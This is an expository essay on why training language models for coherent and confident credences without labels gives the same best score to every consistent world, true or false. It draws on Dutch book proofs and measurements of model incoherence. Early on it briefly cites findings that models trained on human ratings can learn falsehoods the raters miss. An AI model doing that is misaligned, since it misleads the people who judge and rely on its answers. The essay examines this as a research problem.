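# Why training for coherent and confident beliefs, without labels, can settle on any consistent world

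## Training on consistency instead of labels

Label-free supervision trains an AI model on checks of its own answers, without an answer key. In the version based on logic and probability, a training program gives the model related questions and adjusts it so that its answers are consistent with each other and closer to a definite yes or no. Researchers developed the approach mainly for language models, which learn to predict text. They want to use it on questions whose answers people can't reliably grade.

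Ordinary training needs people who can judge answers. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust it by showing it good answers to copy or by having people rate its own answers. These human judgments are called labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can go wrong. A model that learns by imitation picks up common misconceptions along with the facts, and a model that learns from ratings can learn to write falsehoods that the raters fail to detect. Burns, Ye and colleagues attribute these problems to the training objective (the quantity that training pushes up or down) rather than to a lack of ability in the model, so they doubt that larger models alone will fix them.

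### Where answer keys run out

Human graders can be much less accurate than the model they are grading. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. The annotators were right about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A language model reached 80% when given correct labels to learn from, but it did not reach that accuracy when prompted with the annotators' labels.

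Mathematical proofs can be checked line by line, unlike forecasts or judgements about which of two research plans is sounder. Graders still make mistakes with them. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the ten research-level problems of the First Proof challenge, whose authors already had solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company at first thought the model's proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its view after reading the official commentary and further analysis from the community. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* was presenting results on long-standing open problems, which have no existing solutions to compare with.

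One response is to keep the human graders and help them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) reviews some ways to do this: train the judges, build interfaces that make an AI system point to the decisions its work depends on, or break a hard task into parts that people can check and combine their verdicts into a judgment of the whole. The paper considers it unclear whether existing proposals would work for the "fuzzy" research tasks it finds most worrying.

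Label-free supervision removes the graders. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) use the name unsupervised elicitation for the wider family of methods that get accurate answers from a model without ground-truth labels. They score each method against correct answers that they held back, but note that no such answers would be available for a real task beyond human ability. A method could therefore fail on such a task without anyone noticing.

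### What is left to train on

Without labels, training can't grade a single answer, but it can check whether logically related answers are consistent with each other. If a model classifies a claim as true, it should classify the claim's negation as false. It should also assign each part of a conjunction (two claims joined by "and") at least as high a probability as the whole. These checks require no knowledge of the subject.

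Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a forecaster that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, it must put the team's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more, whether or not the forecast is accurate. They ran similar checks on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays chess far better than any human. Rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling rights doesn't change who should win. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's evaluations, which run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, before and after rotating or reflecting them. The two evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the positions. In the most striking examples, Leela's estimate of the chance of winning moved by up to 69%. Even a novice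 could tell from such a difference that at least one evaluation was wrong, though not which one.

Fluri and colleagues used the checks to find faults, while Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* to train models on the checks. They observe that standard training scores each answer separately, so contradictions between answers don't affect the score. Their method uses a consistency function, which takes a group of related questions and the model's answers and, in the simplest version, returns 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training then raises the function's average value.

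Current models still have inconsistencies that such training could correct, even on negation, the simplest relation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negated form in 37–71% of cases. For instance, a model contradicts itself if it answers "Madrid" to both "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?"

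### Propositions, worlds and credences

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false. A consistent world assigns true or false to every proposition in a list without breaking any rule of logic. For example, suppose the list contains A, "this compound dissolves in water", B, "this compound is toxic to fish", and the conjunction "A and B". There are eight ways to assign true or false to these three propositions, but only four are consistent. The conjunction is true in the world where A and B are both true, and false in the three worlds where only A, only B or neither is true. Logic allows all four worlds, and which one is actual depends on the compound's chemistry.

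A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a model gives a proposition. It can often be read directly from a language model. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, an unreviewed preprint, Dragonevskiy (2026) turns each proposition into a yes-or-no or true-or-false question and measures what share of the probability for the first piece of the model's reply goes to affirmative answers. A model's credences in a claim and in its negation should add up to 1. On English true-or-false questions, the median distance of the sum from 1 was about 0.33 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), almost 0 for a 3-billion-parameter model of the same family, and about 0.21 for the 7-billion one. The error therefore did not shrink steadily with size, though all three models are small by current standards.

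A list of credences is coherent if a single probability distribution over the consistent worlds could produce it. For example, suppose the probability is 0.4 that A and B are both true, 0.3 that only A is, 0.2 that only B is, and 0.1 that neither is. Adding up the worlds in which each proposition holds gives 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for their conjunction, so (0.7, 0.6, 0.4) is coherent. The list (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) is incoherent. If A fails with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.4, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.7, so the conjunction must have probability at least 0.3. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states the same property in terms of betting, following a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. Credences are coherent exactly when nobody can combine bets at those odds into a guaranteed profit. Either version can be checked using only the model's own answers.

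Confidence is a separate property. A credence is confident when it is near 0 or 1, so a credence of 0.98 in a false claim is as confident as the same credence in a true one.

Where the truth does come to light, forecasters have a well-tried way of grading credences. A proper scoring rule is a penalty for forecasts that is lowest in expectation when the forecaster reports its real credence. The Brier score is one such rule. It is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. A forecast of 0.8 therefore costs $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the proposition turns out true and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if it turns out false. A forecaster whose real credence is 0.8 expects to pay

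$$0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16.$$

If the same forecaster exaggerates and reports 1, its expected loss rises to 0.20. If it hedges and reports 0.5, its loss is 0.25 whatever happens. In general, a forecaster with credence $p$ that reports $r$ has an expected loss of $p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$, and the second term is zero only when the report is honest.

The score needs an outcome, as Andrews points out about proper scoring rules generally, and nobody has one for the questions that motivate label-free supervision. A training program can still use the model's own credence $p$ in place of the outcome. The expected penalty for an honest report is then $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and shrinks to 0 as the credence approaches 0 or 1. Training that lowers this penalty is a form of sharpening, meaning that it pushes credences towards 0 or 1. The formula still looks like a forecaster's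 score, but it no longer depends on the actual outcome.

### A coherence penalty and a confidence term

Most of the ingredients are now in place. Write $q$ for the list of credences that a model gives to a set of propositions. The general objective has the form

$$L(q) = I(q) + \lambda\, U(q),$$

and training tries to make it as small as possible. $I$ is the coherence penalty: it is zero when the list is coherent and grows as the credences depart from coherence. $U$ is the confidence term: it is large when the credences are undecided and shrinks as they become definite. The positive number $\lambda$ fixes how much the confidence term counts. No symbol in the expression stands for the correct answers.

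Burns and colleagues give a concrete version for a claim and its negation in contrast-consistent search, their method for reading answers out of a model's internal activations. If $a$ is the credence in the claim and $b$ the credence in its negation, the coherence penalty is $(a+b-1)^2$ and the confidence term is the square of the smaller of the two credences. With $\lambda = 1$, some possible answers score as follows.

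| Credence in the claim | Credence in its negation | Coherence penalty | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Burns and colleagues use a confidence term as well as a coherence term because neither is enough alone. A model can get a coherence penalty of zero by assigning 0.5 to every claim and its negation, without using any facts, which the paper calls a degenerate solution. A model that assigns 0 to both a claim and its negation gets a confidence penalty of zero, but contradicts itself as badly as possible.

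Adding logical constraints does not remove the difficulty. A model can coherently assign a credence of 0.5 to A, to B and to "A and B" by putting half its probability on both being true and half on neither. A sufficiently varied set of propositions does rule out 0.5 for everything. If exactly one of three options must hold, for example, they cannot each have a credence of 0.5, but they can each have one third. For any set of propositions, a model can spread its probability evenly over all the consistent worlds. The resulting credences are coherent but depend only on the logical form of the questions, not on their content.

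Something like this happens in practice. Dragonevskiy trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary practice on facts of known truth and a penalty for contradictory credences, in four runs from different random starting points. Two of the runs removed the contradictions but fell to chance on questions that require chaining several comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two patterns in these collapsed runs, one of which was a credence of 0.5 in everything. All four runs included correct answers in training, so the pull towards the empty solution can be strong even when the model has some labels. Pres and colleagues warn of a related failure in ordinary text answers, where a model may become so cautious that it never says enough to contradict itself. Their remedy is to train for consistency alongside the usual objectives, or to keep the model from drifting far from where it started. The usual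 objectives would bring back the need for graders, though, which a confidence term avoids.

Wen and colleagues' Internal Coherence Maximization, a different label-free method, combines a simple logical check with a measure of how well the model can predict each of its labels from all the others.

Burns and colleagues reason that a model's representation of truth has to respect relations such as negation, and that few other features inside the model are likely to do so, which would make it possible to find the representation by looking for a feature that respects them. Forecasting offers some evidence for this approach. Andrews cites 2025 work by Paleka and colleagues in which the consistency of language models' forecasts predicted their accuracy. But nobody had trained those models to be consistent, and the correlation may not hold once consistency becomes the target. Consistent labels can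 also be inaccurate. The blog-post annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, at least by the one rule Wen and colleagues applied (if post A is likelier than post B to be the man's, then B is not likelier than A), but they were right on only 53.8% of the training examples.

Suppose training on the consistency and confidence terms succeeds completely. Across a large set of propositions, the model's credences break no rule of logic or probability, every credence is 0 or 1, and the objective is at its minimum. Nobody has checked the answers, so this does not show that they are true.

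## Coherent beliefs are the convex hull of the consistent worlds

A list of $n$ credences is a point with $n$ coordinates, one for each proposition. A consistent world is also a point, with 1 for each true proposition and 0 for each false one. The coherent lists are exactly the weighted averages of the consistent worlds, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The set of these averages is called the convex hull of the worlds. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

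Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, illustrate this with three propositions about the weather: "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy". Four worlds are consistent. It can be warm and rainy, (1, 1, 1); warm and dry, (1, 0, 0); cold and rainy, (0, 1, 0); or cold and dry, (0, 0, 0). Write $W$, $R$ and $B$ for the credences in "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy". If these are an average of the four worlds, they fix the weight of each one:

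- warm and rainy has weight $B$;
- warm and dry has the rest of the probability of warm, $W - B$;
- cold and rainy has the rest of the probability of rain, $R - B$;
- cold and dry has whatever remains, $1 - W - R + B$.

The credences are coherent exactly when none of the four weights is negative, which means $B \ge 0$, $B \le W$, $B \le R$ and $W + R \le 1 + B$. The four worlds are the corners of a tetrahedron, and each inequality defines one of its faces.

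Now suppose a model gives credences (0.6, 0.7, 0.2). The weights are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and −0.1. The cold and dry world has a negative weight, so the credences lie outside the tetrahedron. They break only the last inequality, because $W + R$ is 1.3 and $1 + B$ is 1.2.

### Why the corners are the consistent worlds

A corner, or vertex, of a convex set is a point that does not lie strictly between two other points of the set. Every consistent world is a vertex of the coherent set. If a world did lie strictly between two coherent lists, it would be a weighted average of them. Where the world has a 1, both lists would need a 1, because no credence exceeds 1. Where it has a 0, both would need a 0, because no credence is below 0. Both lists would then be identical to the world, so they could not be two other points.

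The worlds are the only vertices. A coherent list that is not a world is a weighted average of at least two different worlds, each with positive weight. If $r$ is the weighted average of all but one of these worlds, the list lies strictly between $r$ and the remaining world. These two points are different because the remaining world is a vertex, so it cannot be an average of other worlds. The list is therefore not a vertex.

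A coherent list in which every credence is 0 or 1 must therefore be a consistent world. Any such list is a vertex, by the argument about 1s and 0s, and the only vertices are consistent worlds. In the weather example, four lists are both coherent and completely certain, and one of them matches the actual weather.

### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived at the same set by asking which credences avoid a Dutch book, a combination of bets that loses the model money whatever happens. In his setup, a ticket on a proposition pays 1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise, and the model's credence is the price at which it would buy or sell that ticket. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent assigns 0.6 to one event and 0.5 to another, and exactly one of the two must occur. A bettor who sells the agent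 a ticket on each event collects 1.1 and pays out 1 whichever event occurs.

By de Finetti's theorem, a Dutch book against credences in a finite list of propositions is possible exactly when the credences lie outside the coherent set. De Finetti proved this in 1931 and derived the usual rules of probability from it (Mundici, 2021, *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates*). For example, the rule that the probabilities of incompatible events add up follows from ruling out Dutch books, so it doesn't have to be assumed as an axiom.

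For one direction, suppose the credences $q$ are an average of the worlds, with weight $\pi_j$ on world $w_j$. A bettor stakes $b_i$ on proposition $i$, where a negative stake means selling the ticket to the model. The bettor's profit in world $w_j$ is $\sum_i b_i (w_{ji} - q_i)$, where $w_{ji}$ is 1 if proposition $i$ is true there and 0 if not. Average the profits over the worlds, using the same weights:

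$$\sum_j \pi_j \sum_i b_i (w_{ji} - q_i) = \sum_i b_i \Big(\sum_j \pi_j w_{ji} - q_i\Big) = 0.$$

The bracket on the right is zero because $q_i$ is the weighted average of the $w_{ji}$. Profits that are all positive can't average to zero, so the bettor fails to profit in at least one world.

For the other direction, suppose $q$ lies outside the coherent set, and let $p$ be the nearest coherent point to it in ordinary distance. Use the difference $b = p - q$ as the list of stakes. The bettor then buys tickets whose price is too low and sells tickets whose price is too high. For every coherent point $c$,

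$$b \cdot (c - p) \ge 0,$$

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up. If this were negative for some $c$, a small step from $p$ towards $c$ would stay inside the coherent set and land closer to $q$, which contradicts the choice of $p$. Every world $w$ is a coherent point, so the bettor's profit there is

$$b \cdot (w - q) = b \cdot (w - p) + b \cdot (p - q) \ge 0 + |p - q|^2 > 0.$$

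The profit in every world is at least the squared distance from $q$ to the coherent set, and that completes the proof.

In the weather example, the nearest coherent point to (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) is about (0.567, 0.667, 0.233). It lies on the violated face, where $W + R = 1 + B$, and each credence has moved by a thirtieth. The bettor in the proof therefore sells "warm" and "rainy" and buys "warm and rainy" in equal amounts. With one ticket of each, the bettor collects 0.6 + 0.7 and pays 0.2, a gain of 1.1 before the weather is known.

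| World | Bettor pays out | Bettor receives | Final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and rainy | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Warm and dry | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cold and rainy | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cold and dry | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

At the corrected prices, the same bet would break even in the first three worlds and win only in the cold and dry one, which has zero probability under the corrected credences.

Hess and Levine prove the theorem another way, with Farkas' lemma, a standard result about systems of linear equations. The lemma implies that either some non-negative weights on the worlds reproduce the credences, or some bundle of bets has a negative price but never a negative payoff. In the weather example, that bundle is the bet above plus a guaranteed payment of 1. It pays 1 in the last world in the table and 0 in the other three. Its price is 1 − 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.2 = −0.1, so the model pays the bettor to take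 it.

The Dutch book shows that the credences are incoherent together, but not which one is wrong. Given 0.6 for "warm" and 0.7 for "rainy", any credence from 0.3 to 0.6 in "warm and rainy" would be coherent, so the 0.2 may be the mistake. But lowering "warm" to 0.5 or "rainy" to 0.6 would also make the list coherent. The nearest coherent point spreads the correction evenly because of the shape of the tetrahedron, without using any evidence about the weather. Still, the corrected credences score better than the originals in every world, a result that Predd and colleagues proved for proper scoring rules in general.

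### Guaranteed profit as a distance

A bettor who can win 0.1 can win 100 by multiplying the stakes, so the size of a Dutch book means little until the stakes have a limit. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) cap the total of all stakes at 1 and measure incoherence by the largest profit the bettor can then guarantee:

$$\max_{|b_1| + \dots + |b_n| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i (w_{ji} - q_i).$$

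This is a linear program, a problem of optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. We find the largest number $t$ such that the profit in each world is at least $t$ and the stakes stay within the cap. Standard software solves such problems quickly if the number of worlds is manageable. For the weather credences, the best choice is to stake a third of a unit on each ticket, which guarantees a profit of 0.1/3, or about 0.033.

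Each credence moved by that same amount to reach the nearest coherent point. In general, the guaranteed profit per unit staked equals the distance from $q$ to the coherent set, where distance means the largest change in any single credence. Andrews and Sarkar give a short proof.

1. For fixed stakes, profit is a linear function of the outcome. Its lowest value over the whole coherent set therefore occurs at a vertex, so the worst case over worlds is the same as the worst case over coherent points.
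2. The problem is now a contest between a bettor who chooses stakes to raise the profit and an opponent who chooses a coherent point $c$ to lower it. The minimax theorem says that the value is the same whichever of them moves first.
3. Let the opponent move first. The bettor then does best by putting the whole unit on the proposition where $c$ and $q$ differ most, and earns exactly that difference. The opponent's best choice is the coherent point whose largest difference from $q$ is as small as possible.

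In the weather case, $W + R - B$ is at most 1 for every coherent list, but the model's credences give 1.1. Making them coherent requires changes to the three credences that total at least 0.1, so at least one credence must change by 0.1/3 or more.

Other measures of distance give other penalties. For a claim and its negation, the coherent set is the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Hess and Levine show that Burns and colleagues' coherence penalty, $(a + b - 1)^2$, is twice the squared Euclidean distance from $(a, b)$ to this segment. They propose replacing the penalty with the distance to the coherent set for any number of related propositions, which extends the training method to conjunctions and longer chains of reasoning.

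### What partial checks let through

The linear program needs a constraint for every consistent world, and the number of worlds can double with each new proposition. Thirty logically unrelated propositions allow more than a billion worlds. A cleverer algorithm can help in some cases, but probably not in all of them. Suppose a model gives credence 1 to each of a hundred complicated statements. Its credences are coherent exactly when some world makes all hundred statements true. Deciding whether such a world exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it can take exponential time on some instances. Dragonevskiy points out that checking coherence is also NP-complete for credences between 0 and 1.

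Practical checks therefore look at a few propositions at a time. Dragonevskiy describes this as a limit on the bettor, who may combine tickets on at most $k$ propositions. For a fixed $k$, checking stays manageable as the list grows. But the set of credences that pass can be larger than the set of coherent ones, and the two are guaranteed to match only when $k$ equals the number of propositions on the list.

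The incoherent list (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) from the weather example passes the usual check on a conjunction, since 0.2 is below both 0.6 and 0.7. This check omits the inequality $W + R \le 1 + B$. The set of lists that pass the check has twice the volume of the tetrahedron and a fifth corner at (1, 1, 0). A model at that corner is certain that it will be warm and that it will be rainy, but also certain that it won't be both. Sharpening could push a model there, because every credence at that corner is 0 or 1.

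A check on pairs can fail even more completely, by passing credences when no world satisfies the rules. Suppose three committee members each voted yes or no on a motion, and the rules require every two of them to have voted differently. This is impossible, because with only two ways to vote, at least two of the three must have voted alike. Yet a model that gives 0.5 to each of "Ann voted yes", "Ben voted yes" and "Carol voted yes" passes the check, because for any two members, half the probability can go to the first voting yes and the second no, and half to the reverse. If the model instead treats "Ann and Ben voted differently" and the other two such claims as propositions and gives each a credence of 1, a bettor can sell it a bet on each claim that pays 1 if the claim is true, collecting 3 and paying out at most 2.

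Real models can also pass one coherence check and fail another. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on 50 conjunctions, and Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts. A second set of questions tested whether probabilities keep the right order as a dose or quantity changes, and the same three models reversed the order in 29–33% of cases.

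### How incoherent current models are

Andrews and Sarkar applied the full linear program to forecasts of stock returns. They gave a model 60 days of a stock's returns and divided the next day's possible return into four ranges. They then asked for the probability of each of the 14 events made up of one, two or three ranges, using separate sessions so the model could not see its other answers. For one stock, a model gave 0.4000 to a modest fall, 0.3833 to a modest rise and 0.8167 to either one. The first two add up to only 0.7833, so a bettor who buys the fall and the rise separately and sells the combination makes about 0.011 per unit staked.

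Average profit across 100 such cases ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The 15 models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but a hundredfold difference in average profit corresponded to only a small difference in accuracy.

The way a question was asked mattered a great deal. Andrews and Sarkar ran these variations on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of their models:

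- Asking about all 14 events in one session brought the profit down almost to what rounding alone would produce.
- Adding an irrelevant remark could raise it about tenfold. The largest increases came from a user's gut feeling that the probability was "around 70%" and from a user's optimism about the stock.
- Adding events that link two stocks or several days increased it, even in tests that held the number of events fixed.
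- Averaging five answers to the same question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times.

The near-perfect coherence within one session doesn't show that all of a model's answers come from one probability distribution, because a model that can see its earlier answers may simply make the later ones fit. Filbry and colleagues distinguish coherence within a single chat from coherence across separate chats, and only the second shows that the answers share a distribution.

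Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested newer models on questions that require inferring something unstated. A prompt might give several sources' reports on a claim, along with each source's track record. In separate calls, Potash asked for the probability that the claim is true, the probability that a source is careful, and the probability of the claim given a careful source and given a careless one. Multiplying the probability that the source is careful by the probability of the claim given a careful source yields the credence that both hold. Adding the matching product for a careless source should give the direct answer. The sum and the direct answer differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

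Five other models did worse, with average gaps from 0.15 for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. These gaps are in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where a gap of 0.1 near a probability of 50% is about 2.5 percentage points. On synthetic questions where the prompt stated every number and the answer was a calculation, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The average gap grew to 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Haiku on questions that described the evidence in words and asked about a conjunction of linked claims. The models almost always passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.

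Potash also had exact answers to compare with. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this is arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But two answers that agree can both be wrong. Where the gap was 0.1 or less, the direct answers were still off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average.

Measured coherence also depends on how researchers read out a credence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far the probabilities of a statement and its negation departed from a sum of 1 in Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. The departure was 0.293 when the researchers took the probabilities from the first piece of the model's reply, and 0.122 when the model stated them in words. Dragonevskiy also found that format matters. A 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent within any one question format, with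 a median guaranteed profit of 0.0001 for a bettor. But for 13% of propositions, a bettor could make more than 0.25 per unit staked by buying in one format and selling in another. These conflicts were concentrated in comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, and were almost absent for capital cities.

Dragonevskiy went back to the same answers and found that nearly all of the model's credences were close to 0 or 1, which also helps explain the low figure within one format. Such a model can satisfy many logical checks without knowing much, because a list of credences at any vertex of the coherent set is at distance zero from that set, whether the vertex is the actual world or a false one.

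## Why sharpening scores every consistent world the same

Adding up the expected Brier penalty for an honest report, $p(1-p)$, over a list of $n$ propositions gives a simple confidence penalty:

$$V(q) = \sum_{i=1}^n q_i(1-q_i).$$

For the coherent list (0.7, 0.6, 0.4), $V$ is 0.21 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.69. Let the training objective be $L(q) = I(q) + \lambda V(q)$, where $\lambda$ is positive and $I$ is any coherence penalty that is zero on coherent lists and positive on all others. Then the lists that minimize $L$ are exactly the consistent worlds, and they all score zero.

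Neither term is ever negative, so $L$ can't fall below zero. A consistent world is coherent, so $I$ is zero, and its entries are all 0 or 1, so $V$ is zero. Every consistent world therefore reaches the minimum. Conversely, if a list has $L = 0$, both terms are zero, so the list is coherent and every credence is 0 or 1. The only such lists are the consistent worlds, which are the corners of the coherent set.

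On a warm and rainy day, a model that is certain the weather is cold and dry gets all three propositions in the weather example wrong. For any value of $\lambda$, it has the same score as a model that gets all three right. The objective has an identifiability gap because it gives the same best score to the true answers and to false ones. Where a training run ends up depends on things outside the objective, such as the model's starting credences.

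Partial checks can widen the gap because they add minimisers, like the corner (1, 1, 0) in the weather example, and remove none. The simplest consistency function that Pres and colleagues propose is defined to return 0 for every consistent group of answers, so all such groups tie.

### Other measures of confidence

The proof used only the facts that $q(1-q)$ is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Any other penalty on single propositions with these properties gives the same result, and so does a sum that uses a different penalty or weight for each proposition, so giving more weight to the most important questions doesn't help. The confidence term in contrast-consistent search also has these properties for a coherent pair. The credence in the negation is then $1-q$, so the term is the square of the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$.

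Changing the scoring rule doesn't help either. Write $s(1,p)$ for the penalty on a forecast of $p$ when the proposition is true and $s(0,p)$ for the penalty when it is false. The penalty that a forecaster expects for an honest report is

$$G(p) = p\,s(1,p) + (1-p)\,s(0,p).$$

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd et al., 2007) proves that $G$ is strictly concave for every continuous proper scoring rule, so between any two points its graph lies above the straight line joining them. If the rule gives no penalty to a forecast that is certain and correct, $G$ is zero at both ends and therefore positive everywhere between them. Every such rule yields a sharpening penalty that gives all consistent worlds the same score.

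We could also measure confidence on whole worlds instead of single propositions. Suppose the model's credences come from a distribution that gives world $w_j$ the probability $\pi_j$. The entropy of the distribution, $H(\pi) = -\sum_j \pi_j \ln \pi_j$, is zero when one world has all the probability and positive otherwise. Hess and Levine suggest a confidence term of this kind, using the largest entropy among the distributions that could produce the model's credences. For example, credences of 0.5 in two unrelated propositions could come from an even split between "both true" and "both false", with entropy $\ln 2$, or from an even split over all four worlds, with entropy $\ln 4$, which is the value the term uses.

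The largest entropy is zero at a consistent world, because a corner of the coherent set is not an average of other worlds, so only one distribution can produce it. Any distribution that produces another coherent list must put weight on at least two worlds, so the largest entropy there is positive. The minimisers are again the consistent worlds.

Some measures of confidence score consistent worlds differently. Hess and Levine also suggest rewarding distance from the least decisive coherent list, which in the weather example would favour "warm and rainy" whatever the actual weather.

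### Sharpening without a confidence term

A coherence penalty can push credences towards 0 and 1 by itself. Hess and Levine consider a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, that outputs credences in a claim and its negation. They suppose that random noise with variance $S^2$ disturbs the log-odds of each output. If the coherence penalty comes from the logarithmic scoring rule, its expected value is approximately $S^2 p(1-p)/2$, where $p$ is the credence the probe would output without noise. Noise in the log-odds moves a credence of 0.5 a lot and a credence of 0.99 very little, so a probe can reduce its contradictions by being more certain. The formula has the same form as a term of $V$ and is zero at both $p = 0$ and $p = 1$.

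A similar effect occurs in neurosymbolic learning, which trains neural networks to respect logical rules. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken et al., 2024) gives the example of a traffic light whose red and green lamps may not both be on. The network assigns a probability to each lamp and treats the two as independent, so the probability of breaking the rule is their product. A loss that penalises this product reaches its minimum only when one of the two probabilities is zero. Training therefore makes the network certain that the red lamp is off, or certain that the green one is, with no evidence for either. Credences of 0.5 in each lamp would also be coherent, but the network can't represent "one or the other" because it treats the lamps as independent.

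*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes the diagnosis. Its experiments reproduced the effect with the same loss, but the paper argues that this loss is a truncated form of the original and that the truncation causes the bias. It adds that in semi-supervised learning, where some examples have labels, the loss only supplements the main objective. Under both explanations, nothing in the rule or the loss favored turning off one lamp over the other.

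### How many worlds tie

If $m$ yes-or-no questions have no logical connection, every combination of answers is a consistent world, so there are $2^m$ of them. For 20 questions this is 1,048,576, and only one has every answer right. Half of the worlds have the right answer to any given question, because changing only that answer always gives another consistent world. A world drawn at random therefore has 10 correct answers out of 20 on average. About 2% of the worlds (21,700) have 15 or more.

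Adding a claim's negation to the list adds no worlds, since the claim's truth value determines the negation's. Logical links between the questions reduce the number of worlds, sometimes enormously. Suppose we ask which is higher in each pair of ten mountains, all of different heights. The 45 comparisons have about 35 trillion combinations of answers, but only the 3,628,800 that put the mountains in a single order are consistent.

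The true order is one of these, and so is its reverse, which gets all 45 comparisons wrong but passes every check of the form "if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C". Each order and its reverse have 45 right answers between them, so an order drawn at random still gets half of the comparisons right on average. The links rule out nearly all the combinations, but the remaining ones are no more accurate on average.

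Logic does settle an answer when the opposite answer contradicts itself. The answer is then the same in every consistent world, so the tie between those worlds doesn't affect it. In principle this covers mathematical claims that follow from axioms everyone accepts. But if the list of propositions leaves out the steps of the proof, a check that catches the false answer has to find a proof. No such contradiction exists for questions like how tall a mountain is or whether a compound is toxic to fish.

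### Removing a contradiction improves the score in every world

Of the two parts of the objective, the coherence penalty has a real guarantee behind it. The Brier score of a list $q$ in a world $w$ is the squared distance $|w-q|^2$. Let $p$ be the coherent point nearest to $q$. Since $w - q = (w-p) + (p-q)$,

$$|w-q|^2 = |w-p|^2 + |p-q|^2 + 2\,(w-p)\cdot(p-q).$$

The last term is never negative, by the same inequality that produced the bettor's profit in de Finetti's theorem. So moving from $q$ to $p$ lowers the Brier score by at least $|p-q|^2$, whichever world is actual.

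Predd and colleagues prove the same result for every continuous proper scoring rule: for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible world. Their proof replaces squared distance with a distance derived from the rule, so the nearest coherent forecast depends on the rule. Suppose exactly one of two candidates will win, and a model gives them 0.9 and 0.5. With the Brier score, the nearest coherent credences are 0.7 and 0.3. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecast by $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to what happened, they are 0.75 and 0.25, and the correction lowers the total penalty by about 0.22 whoever wins. Predd and colleagues mostly work with a total penalty that is the sum of the penalties for the separate propositions, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that much weaker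 conditions are enough.

Dragonevskiy extends the Brier version to partial checks. The proof uses only the fact that the lists passing a set of linear checks form a convex set containing all the consistent worlds. Moving a list to the nearest point of that larger set also improves its Brier score in every world, even if the result is still incoherent.

The guarantee covers the penalty but not the number of correct answers. Suppose a model gives 0.55 to a true statement and 0.2 to a paraphrase of it. The nearest coherent list has 0.375 for both, which lowers the total Brier score from 0.843 to 0.781. But with a cut-off at 0.5, the correction takes the model from one right answer to none. Dragonevskiy saw something like this when correcting a model's credences in 412 propositions without training. Accuracy rose from 0.527 to 0.612 on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 0.500 to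 0.468 on pairs of paraphrases.

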